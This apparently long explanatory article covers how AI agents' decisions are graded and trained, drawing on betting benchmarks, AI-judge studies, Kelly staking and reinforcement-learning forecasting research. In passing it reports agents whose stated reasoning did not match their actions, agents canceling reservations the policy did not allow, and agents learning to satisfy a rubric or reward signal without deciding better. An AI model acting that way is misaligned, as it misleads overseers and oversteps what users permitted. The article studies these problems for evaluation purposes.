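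The experiment that showed Claude the rubric is also too small to settle much. Claude's five ordinary runs had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If the three runs with the rubric varied as much, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

24 × √(1/5 + 1/3) = 18 points.

The actual difference was 10.5 points. Confirming a difference that small at *z* = 2 would take over 40 runs of each kind, and a single run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

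Even then, every run would cover the same season. The 2023/24 season had unusually many goals and few draws, so strategies that backed draws did worse than they would in most years. The bookmaker's margin also favors agents that bet little, whether or not they can find good bets. In one run, GPT-5.4 decided it could not beat the market and placed one-penny bets on 60% of matchdays. This was sensible, but it isn't evidence of forecasting skill. If the graders knew how each run had ended, outcome bias would also make the rubric look more predictive than it is.

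The rubric is most useful for finding specific mistakes. Of the 25 runs, 22 had no general method for promoted teams, and in 7 the agent wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it. A developer can fix such mistakes without waiting for a more reliable estimate of profit.

### Newer models and horse racing

Stronger models have since replaced those in the published KellyBench results. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 324 Japanese horse races. Every model lost money on average. The official betting pool keeps about 20% of stakes, so it is much harder to beat than KellyBench's bookmakers.

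JockeyBench has no rubric for strategy, but it grades forecasts separately from profit. Before each race, the agent gives every horse a probability. Apart from a small adjustment, the score is

ln(number of horses × probability given to the winner).

Giving every horse the same chance scores zero. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.523, meaning it typically gave the winner about 1.7 times an equal share. The closing market averaged 0.757, or about 2.1 times. The odds were hidden from the models because, in a separate test where they were visible, every model's forecasts converged on the market price.

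The models ranked differently on forecast scores and returns. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.453 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.270. When a formula set the stakes, Claude lost 21.2% and DeepSeek lost 16.4%. With equal stakes, Claude lost 13.1% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. The returns are too noisy to tell which model bet better, since even with equal stakes, luck over 324 races adds a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

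Xie and colleagues also directly graded each agent's decisions about whether to revise its forecasting program after each day's results. They ran a frozen copy of the original program on the same races as the revised version, so much of the luck canceled out. Revising helped seven of the weaker setups, mainly by correcting overconfidence. It hurt three that overreacted to misleading early data or to a day's luck. The two top-ranked models never revised their programs.

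### Testing whether choices are consistent

A rubric requires someone to decide in advance what a good decision looks like, and experts may disagree. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) instead tests whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. An agent that maximizes expected utility assigns each outcome a probability and a value, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Helzner's method estimates how reliably an agent's choices follow this rule, without needing correct answers or results.

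The model behind the test gives each option a weight of e^(*α* × expected utility), and the agent chooses each option in proportion to its weight. If *α* is 0, the agent chooses at random. The larger *α* is, the more reliably it takes the best option. With two options whose expected utilities differ by *g*, the chance of choosing the better one is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α* × *g*)).

Helzner tested the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model made 300 choices at each of five temperatures, from least to most random. One task was to pick insurance claims to investigate, and the other was to choose between gambles. In the gambles, GPT-4o's *α* fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. If two gambles differed by 0.02 on a scale where the worst payout is 0 and the best is 1, GPT-4o would choose the better one about 90% of the time at the lowest temperature and 74% at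 the highest.

GPT-4o's consistency also fell with temperature in the insurance task, but the results for Claude were inconclusive in both tasks. In the insurance task, the test could reliably detect only a drop of roughly half or more in Claude's *α*, and would probably have missed one as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner also warns against using *α* to rank models by how rational they are, because *α* depends on the task and on the statistical model's assumptions.

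A consistency test is better at catching erratic agents than misinformed ones, because consistent choices can rest on mistaken beliefs. If Claude really believed that Burnley had a 40.1% chance, backing them at 8.00 was consistent with maximizing expected utility, even though the belief was wrong. Helzner's method can't detect such mistakes because it infers the agent's beliefs from its choices and doesn't compare those beliefs with reality. It also revealed little about what the agent believed, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities lead to almost the same choices.

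### An observing agent for machine-learning pipelines

Some decisions break well-established rules, which makes them easier to grade. When an AI agent builds a forecasting model from a dataset, for example, it should not let the test data influence the training. In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) built a second agent that reads the model-building agent's logs without intervening. It scores each decision on appropriateness, consistency with earlier decisions, completeness, efficiency and risk.

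Du and colleagues tested it on 125 decisions, 75 of which contained faults they had planted. It caught 68 of the faults and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 sound decisions. But real agents presumably make fewer mistakes than this. If only 5% of decisions were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, the share of flags that were correct would be

(0.05 × 0.907) / (0.05 × 0.907 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 32%.

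About two in three flags would then be false alarms. It missed the faults whose descriptions contained no obvious warning sign, and naturally occurring mistakes may be more like these. The paper also says in one place that fixed rules did the scoring and in another that a language model did, so it is unclear which the test measured.

In another experiment, the observing agent checked 60 short pieces of reasoning against the logs and judged 75% of them correctly, compared with 27% for a language model without this structure. The observing agent did worst when an agent's stated reasoning did not match its actions, catching only 6 of 12 such cases. This is a serious weakness if graders rely on agents' explanations of their decisions.

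Du and colleagues also reran pipelines with a different choice at one step. Across 45 alternatives, final performance changed by −4.9% to +8.3%, and the choice of model usually mattered most. Like the frozen copies in JockeyBench, these reruns show what one decision contributed. The method works when the developer can easily replay a task, but nobody can rerun an insurance claim to see what a different decision would have cost.

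### How reliable are AI judges?

Human graders are too slow for millions of decisions, so developers often use a language model to grade them. In Im's study, an AI judge read 2,160 tau2-bench conversations and passed or failed each one. The benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final customer records with a stored correct answer, failed 1,007 of them. The judge passed 929 of those conversations (92.3%).

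The stored answers are not perfect either. Based on the 120 conversations that people graded, about a quarter of the failures were correct in people's view, so the judge was right to pass some of them. But the judge did no better when measured against people's grades. It passed about 92% of the conversations in which people thought the agent had mishandled the request. Its verdicts matched theirs 58.4% of the time, barely more than the 56.8% it would have matched by passing everything.

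The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read the same conversation twice. A second reading by the same model mostly repeats the same mistakes, so it can't replace a second grader.

The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. In 11 of the conversations that people graded, the agent had made a change the policy did not allow, such as canceling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11. Stronger models did better, but the strongest one Im tried still passed 6. When given the policy document, that model caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly. A simple program also caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether the agent had made one. Developers should use rules like this wherever they can, and use a judge only for what rules can't check.

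AI judges are often lenient. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study of feedback on students' faulty programs, 14 models recognized over 96% of correct feedback but caught less than 25% of incorrect feedback. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists another weakness, fallacy oversight, in which a judge ignores faulty reasoning and checks only whether the final result is correct.

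A judge's grades also depend on what it is shown. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) made 300 faulty copies of 100 correct runs of a simulated support desk, planting one mistake in each copy, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of mistake did not change the agent's final reply. A judge given only the customer's request and this reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these mistakes, depending on the kind.

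The judge had flagged the correct originals as often as the runs with mistakes, because it was reading identical text. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a true detection rate of zero. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught every mistake of these four kinds and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at noticing promises that the agent had invented in its reply. A smaller model had a 99% detection rate but also flagged every correct run, so it wasn't telling correct runs from faulty ones. Developers should test a judge on pairs like these before relying on it.

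### Do AI judges have outcome bias?

Direct tests of outcome bias in AI judges are hard to find. Nakayashiki cites an experiment by Almeida and colleagues (2024) on hindsight bias, a related error in which knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable. Language models showed much more of this bias than people did when judging legal responsibility. By contrast, Toubia and colleagues' simulated respondents were favorable whatever the outcome, but that model was imitating people rather than grading.

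A developer can run the missing test by adapting Mohammadi's pairs. The developer takes 100 recorded decisions with known odds and makes two copies of each that differ only in whether the decision turned out well. The judge scores every copy in a separate session, so that it can't see the other version. The average gap between the two scores is the judge's outcome bias. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, 100 pairs measure the bias with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the bias is substantial, hiding the outcome from the judge works better than adding a warning to the prompt.

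### Checking the grades against results

Even if a grader is unbiased and consistent, the rubric may reward the wrong things. Where luck plays little part, a developer can check this quickly by comparing scores with results. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a test of answering questions about videos, used three AI judges to score how agents reached their answers, without telling the judges which answers were right. All three gave clearly higher scores to runs that ended in a correct answer. The judges also gave fabricated runs an average of 0.096 and real ones 0.758, so they were not just rewarding a plausible account.

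The same check takes far longer when luck dominates. Suppose decisions with high rubric scores have an edge 5 percentage points greater than those with low scores, and each result has a standard deviation of 1. Confirming the difference at *z* = 2 takes

2 × (2 × 1 / 0.05)² = 3,200 decisions in each group.

Checking the rubric this way is about as slow as grading an agent by its results, but the developer can pool decisions from many agents and then use the rubric on new decisions. The developer should repeat the check if agents start to see the rubric, because they may learn to satisfy it without making better decisions.

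Often nobody learns for certain whether a decision was right. If an agent changes a website to keep visitors longer, an experiment gives only noisy evidence about whether the change worked. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) shows how to put limits on the share of correct decisions in such cases using e-values, which measure evidence against a claim. If the claim is true, its e-value averages at most 1, so a large value is a reason to doubt the claim.

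Let *e* be the e-value against the claim that a decision was correct. In a simple version of the method, the upper limit on the share of correct decisions is the average of 2 − *e*, counting any negative number as zero. Suppose an agent makes ten changes. For four of them, *e* is above 2, and for the other six it is 0.8. The upper limit is

(4 × 0 + 6 × 1.2) / 10 = 72%.

The limit is valid on average, though it can be too low in a particular case. The developer can get a lower limit by applying the same calculation to the claim that each decision was wrong. If the experiments provide no information, all the e-values are 1 and the limits are 0% and 100%. To test a rubric, the developer can calculate the limits separately for high-scoring and low-scoring decisions. If the two ranges overlap, the results do not yet show that the rubric identifies better decisions.

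## Judging a series of decisions: stake size, rare losses and the weight to give results

Closing line value (CLV) and similar grades leave out how much an agent stakes, so an agent can choose only good bets, score well and still go broke. Suppose an agent bets on heads at even money, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time, which gives each bet an edge of 20%. If the agent stakes its whole bankroll on each flip, its average bankroll after ten flips is 6.2 times its starting amount. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6% of cases in which all ten flips land heads, and the agent goes broke in the other 99.4%.

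People make this mistake even when they know the odds. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin of this kind. Most were economics and finance students or young finance professionals. Winnings were capped at $250, and anyone who always staked between 10% and 20% of their money on heads had about a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% reached or came close to it, and 28% lost nearly everything. Eighteen people staked all their money on a single flip.

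Language models also go broke more often when they control the stake. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models had bankruptcy rates between 0% and 3.1% when every bet was $10, and between 5% and 72% when they could choose stakes from $5 to $100. Some of the increase may come from allowing larger bets, but the models also chased their losses. After one loss, the stake rose by 58% as a share of the remaining money, compared with 10% when the stake was fixed. Six of 25 runs went bankrupt in KellyBench, and Grady and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi K2.5 accidentally bet 98% of its remaining bankroll on one match.

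### The Kelly formula

The Bell Labs researcher John Kelly worked out how much to stake in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). For a bet at decimal odds *d* with a win probability *p*, the share of the bankroll that makes it grow fastest in the long run is

*f* = (*p* × *d* − 1) / (*d* − 1),

which is the edge divided by the profit on a winning one-unit bet. An even-money bet that wins 51.5% of the time has an edge of 3%, so the best stake is 0.03 / 1, or 3% of the bankroll.

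The formula comes from maximizing the average logarithm of the bankroll. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *f* × (*d* − 1) and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so the average log growth per bet is

*p* × ln(1 + *f* × (*d* − 1)) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*).

Kelly chose the logarithm because logs add up from one bet to the next, so their average approaches a fixed value over many bets. The table applies this to the bet that wins 51.5% of the time. The last column gives the median bankroll for an agent that starts with $1,000.

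| Stake | Log growth per bet | Bankroll after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | +0.034% | $1,400 |
| 3% | +0.045% | $1,570 |
| 6% | 0.00% | $1,000 |
| 10% | −0.20% | $130 |
| 30% | −3.8% | less than a cent |

All five agents make the same bets with the same 3% edge, so they would get the same CLV. With a 30% stake, the average bankroll grows by 0.9% per bet, but a few very lucky runs account for all of that growth. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) describes the same pattern for a coin that wins 53% of the time. The best stake is 6% of the bankroll, and anyone who keeps staking more than about 12% will almost surely be ruined.

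Stake size matters in this way only when gains and losses compound. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, and who should therefore make the bet with the highest expected profit. An agent that approves thousands of small refunds for a large company is in much the same position, so it can fairly be graded by its average edge.

### One score for the forecast and the stake

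The agent doesn't know the true chance of winning, so it has to calculate its stake from an estimate. If the estimate is too high, the stake will be too. The cost of this error depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far an estimate is from the truth. For a true chance *r* and an estimate *a*, it is

D(*r*, *a*) = *r* × ln(*r* / *a*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *r*) / (1 − *a*)).

It is zero when the estimate is correct and grows as the estimate gets worse. With more than two outcomes, each outcome has its own such term.

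Let *m* be the probability implied by the odds, and suppose the odds include no margin. An agent that follows the Kelly formula then multiplies its bankroll by *a* / *m* when it wins and by (1 − *a*) / (1 − *m*) when it loses. Its average log growth is

*r* × ln(*a* / *m*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *a*) / (1 − *m*)) = D(*r*, *m*) − D(*r*, *a*).

The two sides are equal because ln(*a* / *m*) = ln(*r* / *m*) − ln(*r* / *a*), and the same holds for the losing side. Growth therefore equals the market's distance from the truth minus the agent's.

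In the example of the 51.5% bet, the market's estimate is 50% and its divergence is 0.00045. An agent with the correct estimate therefore grows by 0.045% per bet. An agent that believes the chance is 65% will stake 30%. Its divergence is 0.0383, so its growth is 0.00045 − 0.0383, or −3.8%, as in the table. Near even money, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a simpler approximation:

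growth = 2 × (advantage² − error²).

The advantage is how far the true chance exceeds 50%, and the error is how far the agent's estimate is from the true chance. An agent that estimates the chance at 53% when it is really 51.5% has an error as large as its advantage, so its bankroll doesn't grow.

This is why a bad forecast can be profitable with equal stakes but ruinous with Kelly stakes. In Hubáček and Šír's example, a bettor believes that a 60% chance is 90% and bets at odds of 2.00. With equal stakes, the bettor still makes 20% on average. The Kelly formula would have the bettor stake 80% of the bankroll, for log growth of −29% per bet. Many bettors therefore stake only half of what the formula gives. Near even money, the half stake keeps about three-quarters of the growth when the estimate is right, and the bankroll still grows unless the bettor overestimates the edge more than fourfold.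 With the full stake, growth stops at a twofold overestimate.

To grade a real bet, the developer can use the fair closing probability *c* in place of the unknown true chance:

score = *c* × ln(1 + *f* × (*d* − 1)) + (1 − *c*) × ln(1 − *f*).

Average log growth combines the agent's choice of bet and its stake into a single score, without using the result. For example, the tennis bet at 2.10 with a fair closing probability of 50% has a CLV of 5% whatever the stake. Its average log growth is +0.11% with the best stake, 4.5% of the bankroll, but −1.2% with a stake of 20%. If the agent has several bets open at once, the developer should calculate the average log growth of the whole bankroll, because bets that are each small enough can be too large together.

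The score works even if the agent doesn't use the Kelly formula. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) proves that the growth lost through a poor choice of stakes equals the divergence between the true probabilities and the beliefs that would have made those stakes optimal. A 20% stake at 2.10 would be optimal for someone who gave the player a 58% chance. The divergence between 50% and 58% is 0.013, which equals the gap between the two scores.

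The difference in divergence can also be estimated from results by using log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). All five models in KellyBench had a higher log loss than the market on the bets they placed, by 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and by 0.080 for Kimi K2.5. Full Kelly stakes based on those forecasts, at odds without a margin, would have had log growth of roughly −1.6% to −8% per bet that season.

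### Rare, severe losses

Suppose an agent buys parts for a factory. Each week, it can save $10,000 by ordering everything from the cheapest supplier instead of splitting the order between two. A benchmark based on the prices of parts would value that choice at +$10,000. But each week the supplier has a 0.5% chance of failing, which would stop the factory and cost $3 million. That risk costs an average of $15,000 a week, so the decision loses an average of $5,000.

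The results may not show this for years. With a 0.5% chance of failure each week, the chance of no failure in 100 weeks is 0.995^100, or 61%. If there is no failure, both the results and the benchmark show the agent saving $10,000 a week, and both are wrong because neither accounts for the rare failure.

A record without failures still puts a limit on how common they can be. If the chance of failure is *x*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *x*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *x* gives approximately

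*x* = 3 / *n*.

After *n* weeks without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the weekly failure rate is below 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. After 100 weeks without a failure, the factory can rule out only rates above 3% a week, and a 3% rate would cost $90,000 a week on average. The cheap supplier is worth using if the rate is below 0.33%. Confirming that would take 900 weeks without a failure, or more than 17 years.

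Robot tests have the same problem. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robot skill had to get through 100 attempts without a safety abort. A skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing. A safe skill can also fail the test. One skill failed because of a single abort, but 300 further attempts put its abort rate at essentially zero.

Some tasks call for much lower rates. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a test of agents that configure computer networks, suggests that an agent should damage existing services no more than about once in 100,000 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming this would take 300,000 runs without damage. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that if harm is rare enough, an evaluation of a given size that finds none cannot provide useful evidence of safety. Counting borderline cases as harm can help because it makes the events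 more common. The factory could count late deliveries as well as complete failures, but this helps only if late deliveries predict failures.

Rare losses also affect how much to stake, especially when an agent can lose more than it put in. Thorp gives the example of short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later at whatever they cost. Suppose a trading agent gains 2% of its stake 99.5% of the time, but the share price quadruples the other 0.5% of the time and the agent loses three times its stake. The edge is 0.995 × 0.02 − 0.005 × 3, or 0.49%. For such bets, Thorp divides the edge by the gain times the loss:

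0.0049 / (0.02 × 3) = 8% of the bankroll.

With a third of the bankroll at stake, one bad trade would lose the entire bankroll. If the developer leaves the rare loss out of the calculation, the trade appears never to lose, and the calculation puts no limit on the stake.

The developer therefore has to estimate rare losses separately, for example from supplier failures at other companies. If no such loss has happened yet, the developer should subtract the expected cost from both the benchmark score and the results before combining them. It is also sensible to limit stakes so that the agent can survive the worst loss, since the estimated rate may be wrong.

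### Combining the benchmark score with the results

The developer can combine a precise but possibly biased benchmark score with noisy but unbiased results by taking a weighted average. For two unbiased estimates, the best weights are the inverses of their error variances, as *A selective review on calibration information from similar studies* (2021) explains. The error variance is the square of the standard error. When one estimate may be biased, Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give a formula that also includes the square of the bias. If the errors are independent, the weights are

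- results: 1 / (error variance of the results)
- benchmark: 1 / (error variance of the benchmark score + bias²).

Suppose an agent has made 500 even-money bets with an average CLV of +3% and an average result of −4%. With standard deviations of 1 for profit and 0.1 for CLV, the standard errors are 4.5 and 0.45 percentage points, so the error variances are 20 and 0.2. Earlier tests of the benchmark suggest that its bias is typically about 2 points. The weights are

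- results: 1 / 20 = 0.05
- benchmark: 1 / (0.2 + 2²) = 0.238.

Results therefore get 0.05 / 0.288, or 17% of the weight, and the benchmark gets 83%. The combined estimate of the edge is 0.83 × 3% + 0.17 × (−4%) = +1.8%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The agent is probably better than its results, but the developer can't yet be sure that it has an edge. Ignoring the possible bias would have given the benchmark 99% of the weight and raised the estimate to +2.9%.

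More bets reduce the error in the results but not the bias in the benchmark. The table shows what happens if both averages stay the same as the record grows.

| Bets | Weight on results | Combined edge | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17% | +1.8% | 1.9 points |
| 2,500 | 50% | −0.5% | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 80% | −2.6% | 0.9 points |
| 50,000 | 95% | −3.7% | 0.4 points |

CLV and profit on the same bets are not quite independent, but allowing for this changes the weights at 500 bets by only about half a percentage point. For a bankroll that compounds, the developer can apply the same rule to the log-growth score and the actual change in the log of the bankroll, using their standard errors.

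The bias is the hardest number to choose. One option, studied by Oberst and colleagues, is to estimate it from the gap between the two averages, which is 7 points here. Using 7 points as the bias would raise the weight on results to 71% and change the combined estimate to −2.0%. But after 500 bets, luck alone typically produces a gap of about 4.5 points. Oberst and colleagues point out that, when the two estimates are independent, measuring the bias this way is at least as hard as measuring the edge from results alone. If the developer has a figure from earlier tests on many agents' bets, that is a better choice. It doesn't need to be exact, because with the weights for 500 bets, the combined estimate is more accurate on average than results alone unless the true bias is above 5.3 points.

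No method of combining benchmark grades with results is better than results alone for every possible bias. In simulations by Oberst and colleagues, the methods generally did worst when the bias was large enough to distort the estimate but too small to detect reliably. The developer should therefore keep checking the gap between the two numbers as the record grows. After 500 bets, a gap of 7 points is unremarkable, at about 1.4 times what luck and a 2-point bias would typically produce together. After 10,000 bets, the same gap would be more than three times the typical size, and the developer should look for a fault in the benchmark instead of averaging the two numbers.

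## Using the grades to train an agent: process supervision and outcome-based reward hacking

Suppose a developer is training an AI forecaster on events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and the forecaster sometimes answers 70% and sometimes 95%. The developer rewards low Brier scores, calculated here as the squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). The average scores are

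- for a forecast of 0.70: 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21
- for a forecast of 0.95: 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725.

The better answer is therefore 70%. But when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, the 95% forecast scores 0.0025 and the 70% forecast scores 0.09 (lower is better), so the worse forecast gets the higher reward. The better forecast scores better on average only because the penalty for answering 95% is so large when the event doesn't happen.

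### Rewarding results or market prices

A model trained on only a few results can easily learn to favor the worse forecast. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 95% has a 15% chance of beating the correct forecast of 70% on total score after 10 events. That chance falls to 2% after 50 events and 0.2% after 100. Smaller errors take more events to detect. At *z* = 3, it takes about 120 events to tell a forecast of 95% from one of 70%, but about 3,000 to tell 75% from 70%.

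The developer could instead reward the forecaster for being close to the market price. If the price correctly implies a 70% chance, the forecaster can learn this from a single event, because the reward doesn't depend on the result. But if the price wrongly implies 60%, the forecaster will learn 60% no matter how many events it sees.

Suppose the market makes this 10-point mistake on every event of a certain kind. The squared error of the price is 0.10², or 0.01. The squared error of the frequency observed in *n* results averages 0.7 × 0.3 / *n*, which falls to 0.01 when *n* is 21. The results therefore become a better guide than the price once there are more than 21 similar events.

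The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trading variance for bias. Results are authoritative, but they arrive late and show little about which search or argument helped. Prices are available throughout, but they include errors from thin trading and from traders who copy each other.

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend training on market prices for events with few precedents, such as presidential elections, and on results for events with many. They warn that a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. They also describe a compromise that accepts any forecast between the price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the result. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% would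 count as correct.

They also suggest using a later price, which is the idea behind closing line value (CLV). Suppose news moves the 70% chance to either 90% or 50%, with equal probability, before the market closes. The closing price is right on average and has a variance of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the result. A forecaster rewarded for matching the closing price would need about a fifth as many events as one rewarded for matching the result.

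Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much luck in the results harms training. He trained a small language model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. In the other, it depended on how close the model came to a random result, drawn by treating the right answer as a probability, so an answer of 30 became 100 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the model gave the right answer about 75% of the time in the first version and 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for using the correct format got about 67.5%, so training on the random results worked less well than not rewarding accuracy at all.

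Levy then trained models on the prices of 512 Polymarket questions. Their forecasts were much closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, with a cross-entropy of 0.31 to 0.42 compared with 0.62 (lower is better). But he measured closeness to the market price, not accuracy, so the result shows only that models can learn to reproduce prices quickly. The models he trained on outcomes learned to answer 50% to every question, but they had different questions and a different source of information, so the two approaches can't be compared cleanly. In a note added in October 2026, Levy also says that a flaw in his training method weakens the outcome-based results.

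### Baselines, advantages and a costly shortcut

The flaw concerns a standard method for reducing noise in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. Before each update, the developer subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the model would normally get in that situation. The remainder is an estimate of the action's advantage:

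advantage = expected reward after the action − expected reward in that situation.

Suppose a customer support agent normally resolves 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and these rates serve as baselines. A reply that leads to success 85% of the time on an easy request has an advantage of −5 points. One that leads to success 50% of the time on a hard request has an advantage of +10 points, despite its lower raw reward. Subtracting the baseline, which is a control variate, doesn't change the average direction of training as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action taken.

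Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, compare several ways of estimating the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward. Suppose the forecaster gives two answers, 70% and 95%, to the question from the start of this section. The advantage of the 95% answer is

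- +0.044 if the event happens
- −0.206 if it doesn't.

The average is 0.7 × 0.044 − 0.3 × 0.206 = −0.031, so training correctly discourages answering 95%. The baseline removes the part of the score that both answers share, but luck still affects the comparison between them, since 95% scores better in 70% of cases.

Standard GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With two answers, this turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The average advantage of the 95% answer becomes 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4, so training now encourages the worse forecast. More data can't fix this, because the error is no longer due to luck.

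Bereket and Leskovec found the same problem in larger groups. In simulated data with known probabilities, a model trained with standard GRPO learned to answer every question with 1% or 99%, the most extreme answers available. Its calibration error, the average gap between its forecasts and how often the events happened, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for a model trained without the division. Both models picked the more likely result equally often, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

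*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible results. It proves that subtracting the average preserves the direction of training for a given set of evidence, while dividing by the standard deviation can make forecasts too extreme, too cautious or wrong in some other way. Levy's outcome-based experiments divided by the standard deviation, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage came from luck.

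### How good are outcome-trained forecasters?

With enough questions and without the division, training on results can work well. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones. They used each question only once, because a model that sees a question again just learns its outcome. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket. Training therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market.

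Turtel and colleagues also saw the overconfidence expected from the arithmetic. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, compared with 7.9% without the division. The second model sometimes drifted into Chinese or nonsense, so they added penalties for this.

Newer systems also learn how to look for evidence. Ye and colleagues had a model search for news and forecast the same event on several dates, then scored each forecast against the final result. On their main test, the model's Brier score, summed over all possible results, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every result the same probability scored 0.771. Training on several dates worked better than training on one, probably because the model practiced with different amounts of evidence. The extra dates didn't add independent results. The 1,028 training events produced 3,965 forecasting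 tasks, but all the forecasts for one event were scored against the same result.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained this way did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. This is weak evidence of skill, because the difference is far too small to distinguish from chance and a forecaster that always answered 50% would have done better than both, scoring 0.250. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had excluded those that were nearly settled according to market prices, but the market price still scored 0.189.

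Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its average number of searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. Afifi and colleagues consider the drop in searches a sign of discipline, but a reward based on the final result can't show whether the skipped searches would have helped.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

Process supervision tries to solve that problem by scoring each step. Early work focused on mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers as rewarding steps, but the reasoning behind them was more often wrong. Their best system reduced the share of wrong final answers from 16.8%, the previous record, to 12.7%. The share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

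Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human judgments of individual solution steps and used them to train a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is correct. They used the model to select one of 1,860 attempts at each problem in a hard mathematics test. The selected attempt was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when they selected with a model trained only on final answers and 69.6% when they took the most common answer.

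A grader can check whether a step in a mathematical argument is valid without knowing what comes next. A decision under uncertainty has an expected value, which can be poor even when the reasoning is valid. When Claude Opus 4.6 bet on Burnley in KellyBench, it correctly calculated the edge from its own estimate of their chances, but that estimate was far too high. A grader checking only whether each step followed from the last would have approved the calculation.

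An action's expected value also depends on what the agent does next. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines an action's score as the average final reward when the current agent continues from there. Suppose an expert would win 80% of the time after a bold move, but the agent in training would win only 30%. A safer move that gives the agent a 50% chance of winning would then score higher. The scores therefore have to change as the agent improves.

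Choudhury estimated these values in three stages:

1. Run the agent thousands of times. For each action in each situation, average the final rewards of the runs that included it.
2. Train a process reward model to predict those averages.
3. Train the agent to prefer actions with high predicted values, without letting it change too much at once. Then repeat all three stages with the improved agent.

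In a text game about household tasks, this training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1% over three rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without it, succeeded 76.1% of the time.

### Why randomness makes step rewards harder

Luck affects step scores too if they come from results. If an action succeeds half the time and appears in only four runs, its measured success rate has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Repeating the situation would reduce this error, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents often can't go back after an action such as sending an email or deleting a file.

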